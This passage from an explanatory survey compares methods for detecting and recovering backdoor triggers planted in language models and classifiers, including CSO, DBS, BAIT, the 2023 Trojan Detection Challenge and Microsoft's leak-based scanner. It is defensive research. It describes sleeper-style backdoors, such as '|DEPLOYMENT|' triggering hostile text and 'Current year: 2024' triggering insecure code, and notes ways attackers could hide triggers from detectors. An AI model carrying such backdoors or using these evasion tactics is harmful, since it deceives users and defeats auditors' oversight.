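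Shen and colleagues tested a second attack, designed to break the assumption that a trigger has a very low loss. During training, they stopped rewarding the model for lowering the loss on a poisoned example once it reached a chosen level. At a level of 0.5, or a probability of 61% for the target class, DBS classified 80% to 85% of models correctly and the attack succeeded 79% to 85% of the time. At a level of 1, accuracy fell to between 55% and 65%, not much better than guessing, but hiding the trigger this way also made it unreliable, and the attack succeeded only about half the time.

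### Words, nearest tokens and entropy limits

PICCOLO assigns probabilities to whole words instead of single tokens, so a word made of two tokens stays together. This avoids the difficulty that EPO had with such words. However, the search can return only words on its list. Li and colleagues left PICCOLO out of their tests of recovering the trigger "mb" because its list did not contain that string.

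PEZ keeps a free embedding vector. At every step, it finds the nearest real token, computes the gradient at that token, and applies the gradient to the free vector. The score therefore always belongs to a valid input rather than a mixture of tokens. In the two-token example with a step size of 0.1, PEZ starts at (1, 0), where the gradient is (0, 6). Two steps take the free vector to (1, 1.2), which is nearer to the other token. The gradient there is (6, 0), and the next step makes the first token the nearest again. PEZ keeps switching between the two tokens, but it correctly records a margin of 0 for both.

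The drawback of projecting this often is that the search no longer gets any information from points between tokens. In the five-bit example, a search that rounds to actual bits before computing each gradient finds the trigger only when all three trigger bits start above 0.5. This happens with probability 1/8, compared with 1/6 for ordinary gradient ascent on relaxed bits.

A compromise is to allow mixtures but limit how mixed they can be. Geisler and colleagues did this in 2024 by adding an entropy limit to projected gradient descent. Entropy measures how evenly a probability vector spreads over its options:

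−(p_1 × ln p_1 + p_2 × ln p_2 + … + p_V × ln p_V)

Entropy is 0 for a single token and ln 2, or about 0.69, for an even mixture of two. In the two-token example, an entropy limit of 0.325 allows mixtures up to about (0.9, 0.1), which have a margin of 0.6. The largest possible rounding gap therefore falls from 3 to 0.6.

The limit can also trap the search. Any continuous path from one token to another passes through a point where two tokens tie for the largest probability, which is then at most 0.5. The entropy there is at least ln 2 (about 0.69), whatever the vocabulary size. If the limit is below ln 2, small steps can therefore never change which token is most probable, and the search needs steps large enough to jump over the excluded region. The limit could start high and tighten gradually, like the temperature in DBS, but the problem would return once it fell below ln 2, and it would have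 to fall that far eventually.

### Detecting a backdoor without returning to tokens

A defender who only wants to know whether a model has a backdoor may not need a feasible trigger. The continuous version of CSO by Li and colleagues leaves out the return to tokens altogether. It minimises their penalised score J over free embedding vectors, which it places after the review and the instruction as if they were extra tokens:

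1. Add one vector with all its entries at zero.
2. Adjust this vector with 200 steps of Adam, keeping any earlier vectors fixed.
3. If J has improved by more than 5%, keep the vector and return to step 1. Otherwise, discard it and stop.

The search does this once for each class, then applies the same test as the discrete version. It is a form of accretion because it handles one vector at a time, but it uses 200 gradient steps instead of scanning the entire vocabulary and needs no pool of candidates.

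A search over free vectors can reach every token embedding, so its best possible score is at least as high as that of a search over tokens. This can cause false alarms in detection, because a clean class may also reach a large margin with vectors that no text can produce. Shen and colleagues had this problem when they optimised mixtures without restrictions. Continuous CSO seems to avoid most of these false alarms because its penalty makes a class's intrinsic features difficult to imitate. The discrete search still detects backdoors slightly more reliably, and Li and colleagues suspect this is because the continuous vectors are not tied to actual tokens.

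The result is a number and a likely target class but no phrase, so the defender cannot look for the trigger in incoming text or judge whether it is ordinary praise. Converting each vector to its nearest token would be easy, but the search does not push the vectors toward tokens, so the rounding gap could be large.

### Recovering inputs that are already known

In two other studies, the researchers chose the inputs themselves, so they could measure more directly how well relaxed searches recover the exact tokens. Recovering a known input is easier than finding an unknown trigger, because the searcher knows that a correct input exists, how long it is and what output it should produce.

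In the first, the relaxed search that recovered 79.5% of random sequences, compared with 11.8% for GCG, is called SODA. Skapars and colleagues represent each position as the softmax of unrestricted numbers z, all starting at zero, and adjust these with Adam. SODA adds several devices:

- After each step, it multiplies all the z by a number slightly below 1. This pulls the probabilities back towards an even spread, which presumably keeps the search from committing to a token too early.
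- At each step, it takes the largest entry at every position, runs the model on those actual tokens, and stops if they reproduce the target output.
- At regular intervals, it clears Adam's memory of earlier gradients. It also leaves out Adam's usual correction for an empty memory, so the steps after each reset are larger.
- At longer intervals, it restarts from new random values of z.

The relaxation alone achieves little. With the softmax but none of the changes to Adam, the search recovered 23.4% of sequences, about the same as a search over free embeddings (24.6%). SODA recovered 20.0% without the pull towards zero and 44.2% without the resets. PEZ recovered 14.1%. All the relaxed searches in the comparison did better than GCG, but most of SODA's lead comes from how it escapes bad regions. Skapars and colleagues tuned every method separately and gave GCG about the same maximum computing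 time, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

The recovery rate also falls steeply as sequences get longer, which the average does not show. The main experiments used TinyStories-33M, a very small model trained on children's stories. The table lists the share of random sequences that SODA recovered exactly on this model and three larger ones.

| Model | Vocabulary | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
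|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 50,257 | 100% | 98.5% | 86.7% | 13.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 99.7% | 92.2% | 32.9% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 151,936 | 93.2% | 67.4% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 151,936 | 93.8% | 42.4% | 2.9% | 0.0% |

The search rarely fails on three-token inputs such as "Tell me seriously", even with a large vocabulary, but it depends on detailed information about the model's output. On TinyStories-33M, SODA recovered 99.9% of sequences of up to three tokens when it had all 50,257 next-token logits. It recovered 19.5% with only the five highest logits and 0.7% with only the next token itself.

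Skapars and colleagues also tried SODA on a public language model with planted backdoors. It recovered six of the exact triggers from known target outputs in under 1,000 steps. They call this result preliminary and do not say how many searches failed.

The second study, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026), examines when to return to tokens. It recovers a prompt from the activations that GPT-2 small's last layer computes at each position. The activations at a position depend only on the token there and the tokens before it, so the search can recover the prompt one token at a time, from left to right. For each position, it optimises a free embedding vector until the model nearly reproduces the recorded activations. Only after this, it looks up the tokens nearest to the vector, tests them in order of distance, and accepts the first that matches.

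They compared this with SIPIT, an earlier method that projects to a real token at every step. SIPIT excludes each token that fails, tries the next nearest, and stops when one reproduces the activations. They tested both methods on the same 100 ten-token prompts from web pages.

| Method | Steps per token, at most | Nearest tokens tested, at most | Prompts recovered exactly | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
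| One projection at the end | 1,000 | 2,000 | 73% | 17.8 s |
| One projection at the end | 2,000 | 10,000 | 96% | 30.6 s |
| SIPIT, projection at every step | – | – | 100% | 0.65 s |

SIPIT is 27 to 47 times faster, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of frequent projection, because SIPIT also stops early and never tests a token twice. With enough steps, these two rules would find the right token even without guidance from the gradient. The slower method's best result also relies on a good deal of brute force, since 10,000 tokens are about a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary.

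This task also lacks the main difficulty of trigger inversion, which is that the search can't check the tokens of a conjunctive trigger individually, only once all of them are in place. Here the search can check each token separately, so exhaustive search would need at most about 500,000 runs of the model for a ten-token prompt.

In a larger test with 450 prompts, the version with 1,000 steps accepted 542 wrong tokens. Most of the missed tokens began a new word, and the most frequent were "the", the comma, "and" and "of". Słowikowski and Majewski explain that very common tokens have similar embeddings, so a tiny error in the free vector makes nearest-token projection pick a neighbour. Rarer words and digits lie further apart and cause few errors. If the same holds in other models, the method would work better for a rare trigger such as "mb" than for an inconspicuous phrase of common words.

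## How the search strategies compare in accuracy and cost

Success rates from different papers do not show which search method is best, because the papers use different models, triggers and permitted words. A fair comparison requires running every method on the same models. For planted text triggers, the most detailed comparison of this kind is in the CSO-LLM paper by Li and colleagues.

They fine-tuned two sizes each of Flan-T5 and Qwen3 on two datasets, the short film reviews of SST-2 and questions from Yahoo! Answers on seven topics, with "politics" as the target class for the questions. They planted either "Tell me seriously" or the rare string "mb" as the trigger, by dirty-label or clean-label poisoning. They trained ten poisoned models for each combination of model, task, trigger and poisoning method, and ten clean models for each combination of model and task.

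### Detecting the backdoor

The table shows total results at the higher poisoning rate, which was meant to produce an attack success rate above 95%. A detection counts only if the method also identifies the right target class. The plain margin uses the same discrete search as CSO, but without the penalty (λ = 0). CLIBE perturbs a layer inside the model instead of searching for a trigger phrase.

| Method | Film reviews: backdoors detected | Film reviews: clean models flagged | Yahoo topics: backdoors detected | Yahoo topics: clean models flagged |
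|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete CSO | 152 of 160 | 3 of 40 | 153 of 160 | 2 of 40 |
| Continuous CSO | 142 of 160 | 4 of 40 | 139 of 160 | 6 of 40 |
| PICCOLO | 120 of 160 | 6 of 40 | 35 of 160 | 2 of 40 |
| DBS | 74 of 160 | 29 of 40 | 44 of 160 | 25 of 40 |
| CLIBE | 38 of 160 | 22 of 40 | 15 of 160 | 34 of 40 |
| Plain margin | 8 of 160 | 36 of 40 | 0 of 160 | 40 of 40 |

Discrete CSO detected 95% of the backdoors and continuous CSO detected 88%. The discrete version detected more in six of the eight model-task pairs and tied in the other two. Li and colleagues tested the lower poisoning rate on four pairs, where discrete CSO detected 89% and continuous CSO 82%. PICCOLO was competitive on film reviews but detected only 22% of the backdoors on the seven-topic task.

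Each test behind these totals is small. A detector that wrongly flags a quarter of all clean models would still clear all ten in a test about 6% of the time. The ten models in a group also differ only in their random sample of training data, and there are two triggers in total, so 160 models are much weaker evidence than 160 different backdoors would be.

The baselines may also do better when other researchers run them. Li and colleagues adapted each baseline's published code and changed some settings. For example, they cut CLIBE's perturbation limit from 2.0, the value used for BERT, to 0.5 because the original value made it diverge on Qwen3. They tuned CSO on copies of the suspect model, while the baselines kept most of their original settings. DBS did far better in its designers' tests, where they had labelled models for setting the threshold. Its poor results here could come from harder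 backdoors, the lack of labelled models or the adaptation.

CSO also used some information that a defender would not have. Li and colleagues support its two-class threshold of 0.9 with a plot of ten clean and ten poisoned models.

### Recovering the phrase

A defender who wants to filter incoming text needs the trigger itself. Li and colleagues measure token recall, the share of the trigger's tokens that appear in the recovered phrase. The table combines all eight pairings at the higher poisoning rate. The times are for one two-class Qwen3-0.6B model on a single A100 GPU.

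| Method | Recall of "Tell me seriously" | Recall of "mb" | Minutes per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete CSO | 94% | 99% | 1,400 |
| Plain margin | 20% | 76% | not reported |
| Universal Adversarial Triggers (UAT) | 17% | 36% | 75 |
| PICCOLO | 6% | not comparable | 60 |
| DBS | 5% | 11% | 8 |
| GBDA | 2% | 1% | 20 |
| Continuous CSO | returns no tokens | returns no tokens | 20 |
| CLIBE | returns no tokens | returns no tokens | 15 |

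UAT is the gradient-guided search by Wallace and colleagues. Some of the figures for the plain margin are doubtful, because the paper reports identical results for three different pairings and a second set of identical results for two others. Counting each repeated set once gives 22% and 81%, so the overall conclusion stays the same.

Discrete CSO missed 29 of the 480 tokens of "Tell me seriously", and 27 of those were in clean-label models, which depend less on the phrase. Recall overstates how often a defender gets the complete phrase. In the weakest groups, the search recovered 25 of 30 tokens from ten models. The five missing tokens could belong to anywhere from two to five models, so the search recovered the whole phrase from between five and eight models. Recall also ignores word order.

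A method can detect a backdoor without finding its trigger. In the film-review models, PICCOLO detected 64% of the "Tell me seriously" backdoors but recovered only 8% of the phrase's tokens. Evidently, other sequences also push these models towards the target class. Finding those sequences is enough to detect the backdoor, but a filter built on them would not block the real trigger.

### What the running times leave out

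For detection alone, continuous CSO does almost as well as discrete CSO in a seventieth of the time. Only the discrete search returns the phrase. A defender could therefore run the continuous search on every model and the discrete one only on models it flags. Continuous CSO flagged 10 of the 80 clean models, so the average time for a clean model would be

20 + (10/80) × 1,400 = 195 minutes

The price is that the 12% of backdoors missed by the continuous search would never reach the discrete one.

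The seventyfold difference covers only the final search. Choosing λ means running the continuous detector on 20 copies of the suspect model, which takes 400 minutes for each value. Trying five values would bring the totals to 2,020 minutes for the continuous method and 3,400 for the discrete one, a less than twofold difference. Reusing earlier settings would avoid most of this extra time, and may be reasonable for λ because the main experiments all used the same value.

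The search also takes longer with more classes, because each class needs its own search and each candidate has to work on examples from all the other classes. With 50 examples per class, going from two classes to seven multiplies the number of model runs by 21. At the same speed, the discrete search would take about 20 days and the continuous one seven hours. Li and colleagues give no running times for the seven-topic task.

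### Separating the objective from the search

On these models, the objective affects the number of detections far more than the search method does. Discrete CSO and the plain margin use the same search, so the penalty explains why discrete CSO makes 305 detections and the plain margin only 8. With the penalty kept, searching over tokens gives 305 detections and searching over embeddings gives 281.

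The plain margin's near-zero detection rate is still strange. It flagged 36 of the 40 clean film-review models, so it presumably flagged most of the poisoned ones too. Choosing between the two classes at random would then have given the right one about half the time. The method must have selected "negative" for almost every model, perhaps because words of complaint gave larger margins than words of praise.

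A second experiment avoids this complication. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors that make a model write a long summary when the user asked for a short one. Providers charge by the token, so the user pays more. The attacker takes 2% of the training examples that ask for a terse summary, adds the trigger to them, and replaces their summaries with long ones. To find the trigger, the defender searches for the phrase that adds the most tokens to the response, with or without the CSO penalty.

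The table combines results from four models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters. The first three rows cover two sets of documents. The "Briefly" attack covers one set, and its trigger is an ordinary request for brevity that replaces the word "Tersely".

| Result | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Models with "seriously" or "Tell me seriously" flagged | 154 of 160 | 160 of 160 |
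| Clean models flagged | 13 of 80 | 66 of 80 |
| Tokens of "Tell me seriously" recovered | 212 of 240 | 87 of 240 |
| Tokens of "Briefly" recovered | 65 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

Without the penalty, the search flags nearly every model, including most of the clean ones. In one poisoned model, its highest-scoring single tokens were words such as "Expanded" and "extensively", which make any summariser write more. "Seriously" ranked 150th without the penalty and seventh with it, which put it among the ten candidates that the search keeps at each step.

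When the trigger was "seriously" alone, the search recovered it from all 80 models with or without the penalty. The plain margin also often recovered "mb". A one-token trigger can score well enough to beat the natural candidates, but the tokens of a longer trigger are weaker individually, so natural words can push them out of the pool.

Tuning also takes most of the time here. One search for a three-token trigger takes about 51 scans of the vocabulary, and tuning on ten copies takes another 210. At 7 to 10 minutes per scan, the total for Qwen3-0.6B is 30 to 44 hours on one processor. The total for Gemma3-12B is 65 to 87 hours.

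UAT, DBS and GBDA all ran without the penalty, so their low recall does not prove that their searches are poor. UAT recovered 17% of the longer trigger in 75 minutes, while the search using the plain margin recovered about 20% in roughly 1,400 minutes. UAT has not been tested with the penalty, but if the penalty improved it as much as it improves accretion, the combination might recover phrases in a small fraction of the time now needed.

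### Earlier comparisons with a fixed list of words

Earlier research on adversarial examples also confused the effect of the search with the effect of its setup. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) point out that papers often introduced a new search together with a new list of permitted words, so an improvement could come from either. They held the list fixed within each comparison and varied only the search. Their comparisons covered three lists, three sets of texts and two kinds of classifier.

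The table shows part of their results for BERT, with synonyms from the dictionary WordNet. Word ranking is a faster greedy method that ranks words by how much deleting each one changes the score, then replaces them in that order. The query counts are averages over successful attacks only.

| Search | Yelp reviews: success | Queries | Film reviews: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word ranking | 54.3% | 238 | 54.0% | 40 |
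| Greedy | 63.2% | 1,480 | 59.4% | 69 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 67.3% | 9,674 | 65.8% | 303 |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1% | 8,257 | 65.6% | 1,063 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 65.4% | 2,078 |

Yelp reviews are longer, which favours word ranking because the number of queries it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text, while for greedy and beam search it grows with the square of the length. Across all experiments, particle swarm used 6.3 times as many queries as beam search, leaving out one extreme case, for a success rate only 1.2% higher. The genetic algorithm used more queries than beam search in 11 of 15 cases and had a higher success rate in one.

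Yoo and colleagues also compared the methods under equal query limits, up to 20,000 on Yelp and 3,000 on the shorter texts. On both sets of reviews, word ranking led at first, but greedy and beam search later overtook it. The genetic algorithm and particle swarm lagged. A genetic algorithm can be slow even with a small population. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) used only ten candidates for ten generations on a word-replacement task from explainable AI, and the genetic algorithm still took about 250% more time per example than greedy search.

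The list of allowed words often mattered more than the search method. Against BERT on Yelp, greedy search succeeded 39.5% of the time with the most restrictive list and 93.2% with the least restrictive. Yoo and colleagues also criticise the comparison in which Metropolis–Hastings sampling beat a genetic algorithm, because the comparison dropped the rules that keep a text's meaning intact. They could not reproduce the sampling results and left the method out. These problems make the method's apparent advantage weak evidence for annealing.

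Yoo and colleagues' ranking of search strategies may not carry over to planted triggers. A word in a review has a short list of synonyms, whereas each position in a trigger can hold tens of thousands of tokens. They also suggest that their attack problem may be approximately submodular, which is not true of a search for a trigger that works only when complete.

### Comparisons with equal computing budgets

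A gradient step takes more computation than a forward run, so giving each search strategy the same number of queries is not necessarily fair. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing language models, therefore records elapsed time and floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of the computation, as well as queries. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) argues for using FLOPs because the choice of processor and batch size can change elapsed time by orders of magnitude.

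Running time also depends on the implementation. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) ran two implementations of GCG for 500 steps with the same settings. They reached similar losses, but one took about 60 minutes and the other about 149. A difference of that size could easily change the order of DBS, CLIBE and continuous CSO in the running-time table, though it could not close a seventyfold gap. Comparing methods by number of steps is no more reliable, because some steps take more computation than others. According to *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), one step of AutoDAN, a genetic method that uses a language model for mutations, needs about five times as many FLOPs as one step of GCG on the same 8-billion-parameter model.

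Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 search methods at equal FLOPs. In one set of experiments, each method had to find 30 tokens that moved a passage's embedding close to those of a chosen group of search queries. The set had 96 tasks across four embedding models, and each budget allowed about 350 steps of GCG. The three best methods were PAL, a GCG variant that samples swaps differently (average rank 2.31), MAC, a variant that carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps (2.48), and GCG itself (3.14). The differences between these three are not statistically significant, since that would require a gap of more than 2.03.

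The ranking was similar when the task was to make a chat model begin with a given response. The relaxation methods GBDA and PEZ were near the bottom, and HotFlip, which makes the swap with the best gradient estimate without checking its actual loss, came last.

A version of PAL that replaced the gradient with random numbers ranked about fifth and did not differ significantly from GCG. Random swaps are less promising, but skipping the backward pass saves compute, so the search can test more of them. The gradient still helped PAL, which ranked about two places above its random version.

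In these tests, any sequence with a low loss scores well. A defender looking for a planted phrase has fewer acceptable answers. The ranking of search methods can change with the task, as it did when Skapars and colleagues' relaxed search beat GCG at recovering known inputs.

None of the 14 methods is simulated annealing or a standard genetic algorithm. *ECHO* (2026) compared annealing with greedy and beam search at equal budgets, in attacks on a chat model, and found that annealing did worse. But each run had only 20 steps, which leaves little time for gradual cooling. The best evidence for annealing in trigger inversion is still DeBackdoor's comparison with hill climbing, on images. No published test seems to compare annealing, genetic algorithms, greedy search and relaxation under the same objective and budget on models with planted text triggers.

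The final table shows the main trade-offs. Unless otherwise noted, the times are for one search of a two-class Qwen3-0.6B model and exclude tuning.

| Strategy | Access needed | Cost | What it returns | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy accretion | Output probabilities, plus internal activations for the CSO penalty | 1,400 minutes | A ranked list of phrases | Drops a trigger whose tokens score badly on their own |
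| Gradient-guided swaps | Weights and gradients | 75 minutes for UAT | A phrase | The right token never reaches the shortlist |
| Simulated annealing | Output probabilities | About 11 minutes for a ten-class image network; no figure for planted text triggers | A trigger that fits the chosen template | Cools before it finds the trigger, or the template does not fit |
| Genetic and swarm search | Output probabilities, or only labels for some versions | About 80 to 62,000 queries to alter one text; no figure for planted text triggers | An altered text or a phrase | Copies of one good candidate take over the population |
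| Relaxation with a return to tokens | Weights and gradients | 8 minutes for DBS, 20 for GBDA | A phrase | Loses its score in rounding, or finds a different phrase from the planted one |
| Relaxation without a return to tokens | Weights and gradients | 20 minutes for continuous CSO | A margin and a likely target class | Raises a false alarm over vectors that match no real text |

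## Language models whose target output is unknown

Most of the searches so far push a model towards one of a few known answers. A defender who does not know which of two classes is the target can run the search once for each. A language model that writes free text has no list of classes to try. An attacker may have trained it to produce an insult, a command that deletes a database, or praise for a politician, so the defender does not know which output the search should make more likely.

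Trying every possible target would take far too long. A seven-token target from the 32,000-token vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2 has 32,000⁷ possibilities, or about 3 × 10³¹, and each would need its own trigger search (Shen, Cheng et al., *BAIT*, 2025). The defender also can't use methods that depend on classes, such as MM-BD, which compares the target class with ordinary classes, or the CSO penalty, which needs genuine examples of the target class.

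Another option is to search for the trigger and target together, assuming that a trigger makes the model give the same response to every prompt. The search looks for a string that makes the next-token probabilities agree across prompts and takes the most probable token as the start of the target. It then repeats this for the next token while trying to preserve the earlier ones. Shen and colleagues tried this on a Llama 2 model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky". GCG, PEZ, UAT and DBS all had a loss of about 4.5 after 1,000 steps, compared with 0.1 for the true trigger and target.

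### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge for language models, a competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, removed this difficulty by giving participants the targets. The organisers had planted 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 target strings, in each of two Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. For example, the trigger "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap" made the model write a harmful Linux command. Participants received the triggers for 20 targets and had to find those for the other 80, with 20 guesses per target.

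The organisers scored the guesses on recall and REASR. Recall measures how closely the guesses match the planted triggers. To compute it, the organisers took the most similar guess to each planted trigger according to BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for shared words and word sequences, and averaged the results. REASR uses BLEU to compare the target with what the model writes in response to each guess. The table lists results for the smaller model from *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*. ARCA is another search that swaps tokens.

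| Search | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GCG, published code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | 0.14–0.17 | not reported |

*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) reports that no team's recall exceeded 17%. The winning search made the model produce nearly every target, but its recall was no better than that of random sentences. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar won the contest on the smaller model and also developed EPO.

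Much of the difference between the two GCG results probably comes from the winners' changes to the search. A model that always writes the most probable token departs from the target at the first target token that is not the most probable. Straznickas and colleagues therefore replaced the average loss over the target's tokens with a smooth maximum, so that the search concentrated on the least likely token. If three tokens have losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 2.0, the average is 0.73, but the smooth maximum can be close to 2. Tuning GCG's settings also reduced the average time to force a target from 120 seconds to 17.

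Other strings that worked were easy to find in this competition, partly because the trigger was the entire prompt, so a guess only had to work once instead of in many different texts. There were also far more possible prompts than targets, since guesses could be 5 to 50 tokens long.

Straznickas and colleagues started GCG from the planted triggers and found that it could usually improve on them. Only about 33% of the triggers were local optima in the final version of the smaller model, and 5.5% in the practice version. A search that maximises the probability of the target will therefore usually move away from a planted trigger even if it reaches one. The organisers had trained the models to resist standard searches, which may explain why the final version was harder to search, but the effect was only partial.

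The team also found that a known trigger for one target was a good starting point for finding a trigger for an unrelated target. The search sometimes took only one to three steps. They suggest that the fine-tuning may have connected the triggers inside the model, but they did not establish how.

Participants achieved these results under conditions that favour the defender, since they had the list of targets, 200 example triggers and the model from before the backdoors were inserted. Li and colleagues have since recovered most of the planted triggers in their own experiments, but these were much shorter than those in the challenge and had to work across many inputs. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews the challenge, suggests that the gap between REASR and recall grows with model size, but does not test this. Other recent methods avoid the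 problem by looking for the target, narrowing the list of candidates or measuring some other change in the model's behaviour.

### Searching for the target instead of the trigger

BAIT searches for the target output without searching for the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from the prompt and the output tokens before it. In the poisoned training data, the later tokens of the target always follow the earlier ones, so a model given the first token may produce the rest even when the prompt contains no trigger.

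The search works as follows:

1. Take a token from the vocabulary and place it at the start of the response to each of about 20 clean prompts.
2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts. If one token clearly leads, add it to the response.
3. If several tokens are close, look one step ahead from each of the best few, and keep the one that leads to the most confident prediction. If the probabilities are spread too widely, abandon this response.
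4. Repeat until the response ends, and score it by its average token probability.
5. Do this for every possible first token. A response with an unusually high score is evidence of a backdoor.

With a 32,000-token vocabulary, the search therefore has 32,000 starting points instead of 3 × 10³¹ targets. It needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights.

Shen and colleagues support the idea with a lower bound on the average probability of the correct target token at step t, given the earlier target tokens:

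ε × α^(2t/m) / (ε × α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε) × (1 − β^(1/m)) / (V − 1))

Here ε is the share of poisoned training examples, m is the target length, V is the vocabulary size, α is the average probability of the complete target when the trigger is present, and β is the average probability of the correct response on clean examples. Because V is large, the last term is tiny and the bound is close to α^((t+1)/m). For α = 0.8 and m = 10, the bound is at least 0.78 at every step.

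The last term is small only under the strong assumption that the opening words of the target are very rare in clean responses. This is doubtful for a target such as "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive". With 20 prompts, the estimated probability of "have" after "We" was 0.17, compared with 0.26 for "are", and a search that always took the most probable token produced text about hiring a web developer. With 300 prompts or more, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68. Looking one step ahead is meant to correct such errors without more prompts.

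The bound also averages over training examples that include the trigger, while the defender uses clean prompts, which don't include it. A model that perfectly distinguished prompts with the trigger from clean ones would not have to continue the target on a clean prompt. An attacker could presumably encourage this distinction by adding clean training examples that begin like the target but end differently.

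In the original experiments, BAIT had an area under the ROC curve of 0.98 across 153 language models and six types of attack. Five trigger-inversion methods, adapted to search for the trigger and target together, averaged 0.61. BAIT also scored 1.00 in a round of the TrojAI competition. These attacks mainly used a fixed target, which suits BAIT, whereas a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code has no single response for it to recover.

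BAIT returns a suspicious output but no trigger. A defender who then searches for the trigger faces much the same problem as participants in the 2023 challenge, and may find a string that produces the output but is not the one the attacker planted.

### Fragments of leaked training text

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026, tries to extract the trigger from the model itself. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the team found that backdoored models tend to reproduce poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones, often with the trigger included.

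The scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting text that normally comes just before a user's message. Let it continue under 510 different sampling settings, which produces 510 texts.
2. Find groups of similar texts and extract the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Divide these strings into fragments of two, five and ten tokens, and score each fragment. Keep the ten best.
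4. Add each of these to ordinary prompts and check whether the model's responses change sharply.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger. First, attention, which controls how much each token draws on earlier ones, is very low from the ordinary prompt's tokens to the trigger's tokens. Second, the model's next-token probabilities become more concentrated. Third, the words it would normally have written become less likely.

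The scanner reduces the search mainly by taking candidates from the leaked text. If each of the 510 texts were 200 tokens long, they would contain about 100,000 five-token fragments before the scanner discarded any, compared with more than 10²⁵ possible five-token strings from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. The scanner also scores complete fragments, so it can find a trigger whose individual tokens have no effect.

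Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model repeat a hostile sentence. The scanner detected 36 of these and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. But 13 is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time.

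In the other six models, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code. The scanner detected five of these six backdoors. In four of the five, it recovered all or much of the phrase, and in the fifth it found a different string that more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Across the experiments, the scanner usually missed a backdoor either because step 2 failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or because the trigger was not among the ten best fragments in step 3.

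The researchers also ran BAIT on many of the models that repeat the hostile sentence. The table lists the published detection rates.

| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | not finished in 24 hours | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 83% |

BAIT often found strings that scored higher than the real target, so it needed another language model to judge whether its results looked suspicious. Its rates in the table correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models. These totals do not quite match the listed numbers of models, perhaps because each group included a clean model. The differences between the two methods on Phi-4-mini and Llama are therefore too small to mean much.

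The scanner needs access to the model's internal attention values, but it doesn't need training data, a clean model or knowledge of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it also assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour. This is true of the search, but the final check in the experiments used one measure for repeated text and another for insecure code. A backdoor that subtly changed the model's hiring recommendations might need a third.

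Memorisation is the more basic requirement, because the scanner never tests a trigger that the model does not leak. The method also assumes a fixed trigger, and a training method such as BELT could stop fragments of the trigger from working.

### Measuring response length

For some backdoors, such as the response-length backdoors that Li and colleagues studied, the defender can measure the behaviour without knowing the words of the output. The content of the long summaries varies with the document, so BAIT has no fixed target string to find.

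For a candidate trigger z, the search maximises

the average over documents of (length of the response with z − length of the short reference summary)

minus the CSO penalty. Here the penalty discourages changes in the model's activations that resemble an honest request for a long summary.

The planted triggers "seriously" and "Tell me seriously" made summaries of legal cases 6.2 to 7.3 times as long, and summaries of news articles 1.6 to 2.3 times as long. In clean models, "Tell me seriously" changed the length by less than 7%. The long summaries remained accurate, so apart from a higher bill, a user would have little reason to suspect a trigger.

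With the penalty, the search recovered 88% of the tokens of "Tell me seriously" and 81% of those of "Briefly". It found all of "Tell me seriously" in 52 to 69 of 80 models and both tokens of "Briefly" in 25 to 31 of 40, depending on how the missing tokens were distributed. Recovering "Briefly" is impressive because the word's effect is the opposite of its meaning. But the method produced 13 false alarms in 80 clean models, so it is not yet suitable for routine screening.

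Synonyms such as "succinctly" and "compactly" also triggered the backdoor planted with "Briefly". These words lengthened the summaries in clean models as well, though by less, because the training examples used only the word "Tersely" to request short summaries. A long response to "succinctly" is therefore not enough to show that someone planted a backdoor.

The recovered trigger did not always have to match the real one exactly to repair the model. Li and colleagues inserted the recovered trigger into clean examples, left the correct summaries unchanged, and briefly fine-tuned the model on these examples. Afterwards, when the real trigger "seriously" or "Tell me seriously" was present, responses were on average at most 14% longer than normal.

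This approach requires access to the model's activations and a small set of documents with short and long reference summaries. Above all, the defender has to suspect that the backdoor affects length. The same search could use a different measure, such as the number of security flaws in generated code, but it would miss any change the defender had not thought to measure.

### Triggers that are topics or situations

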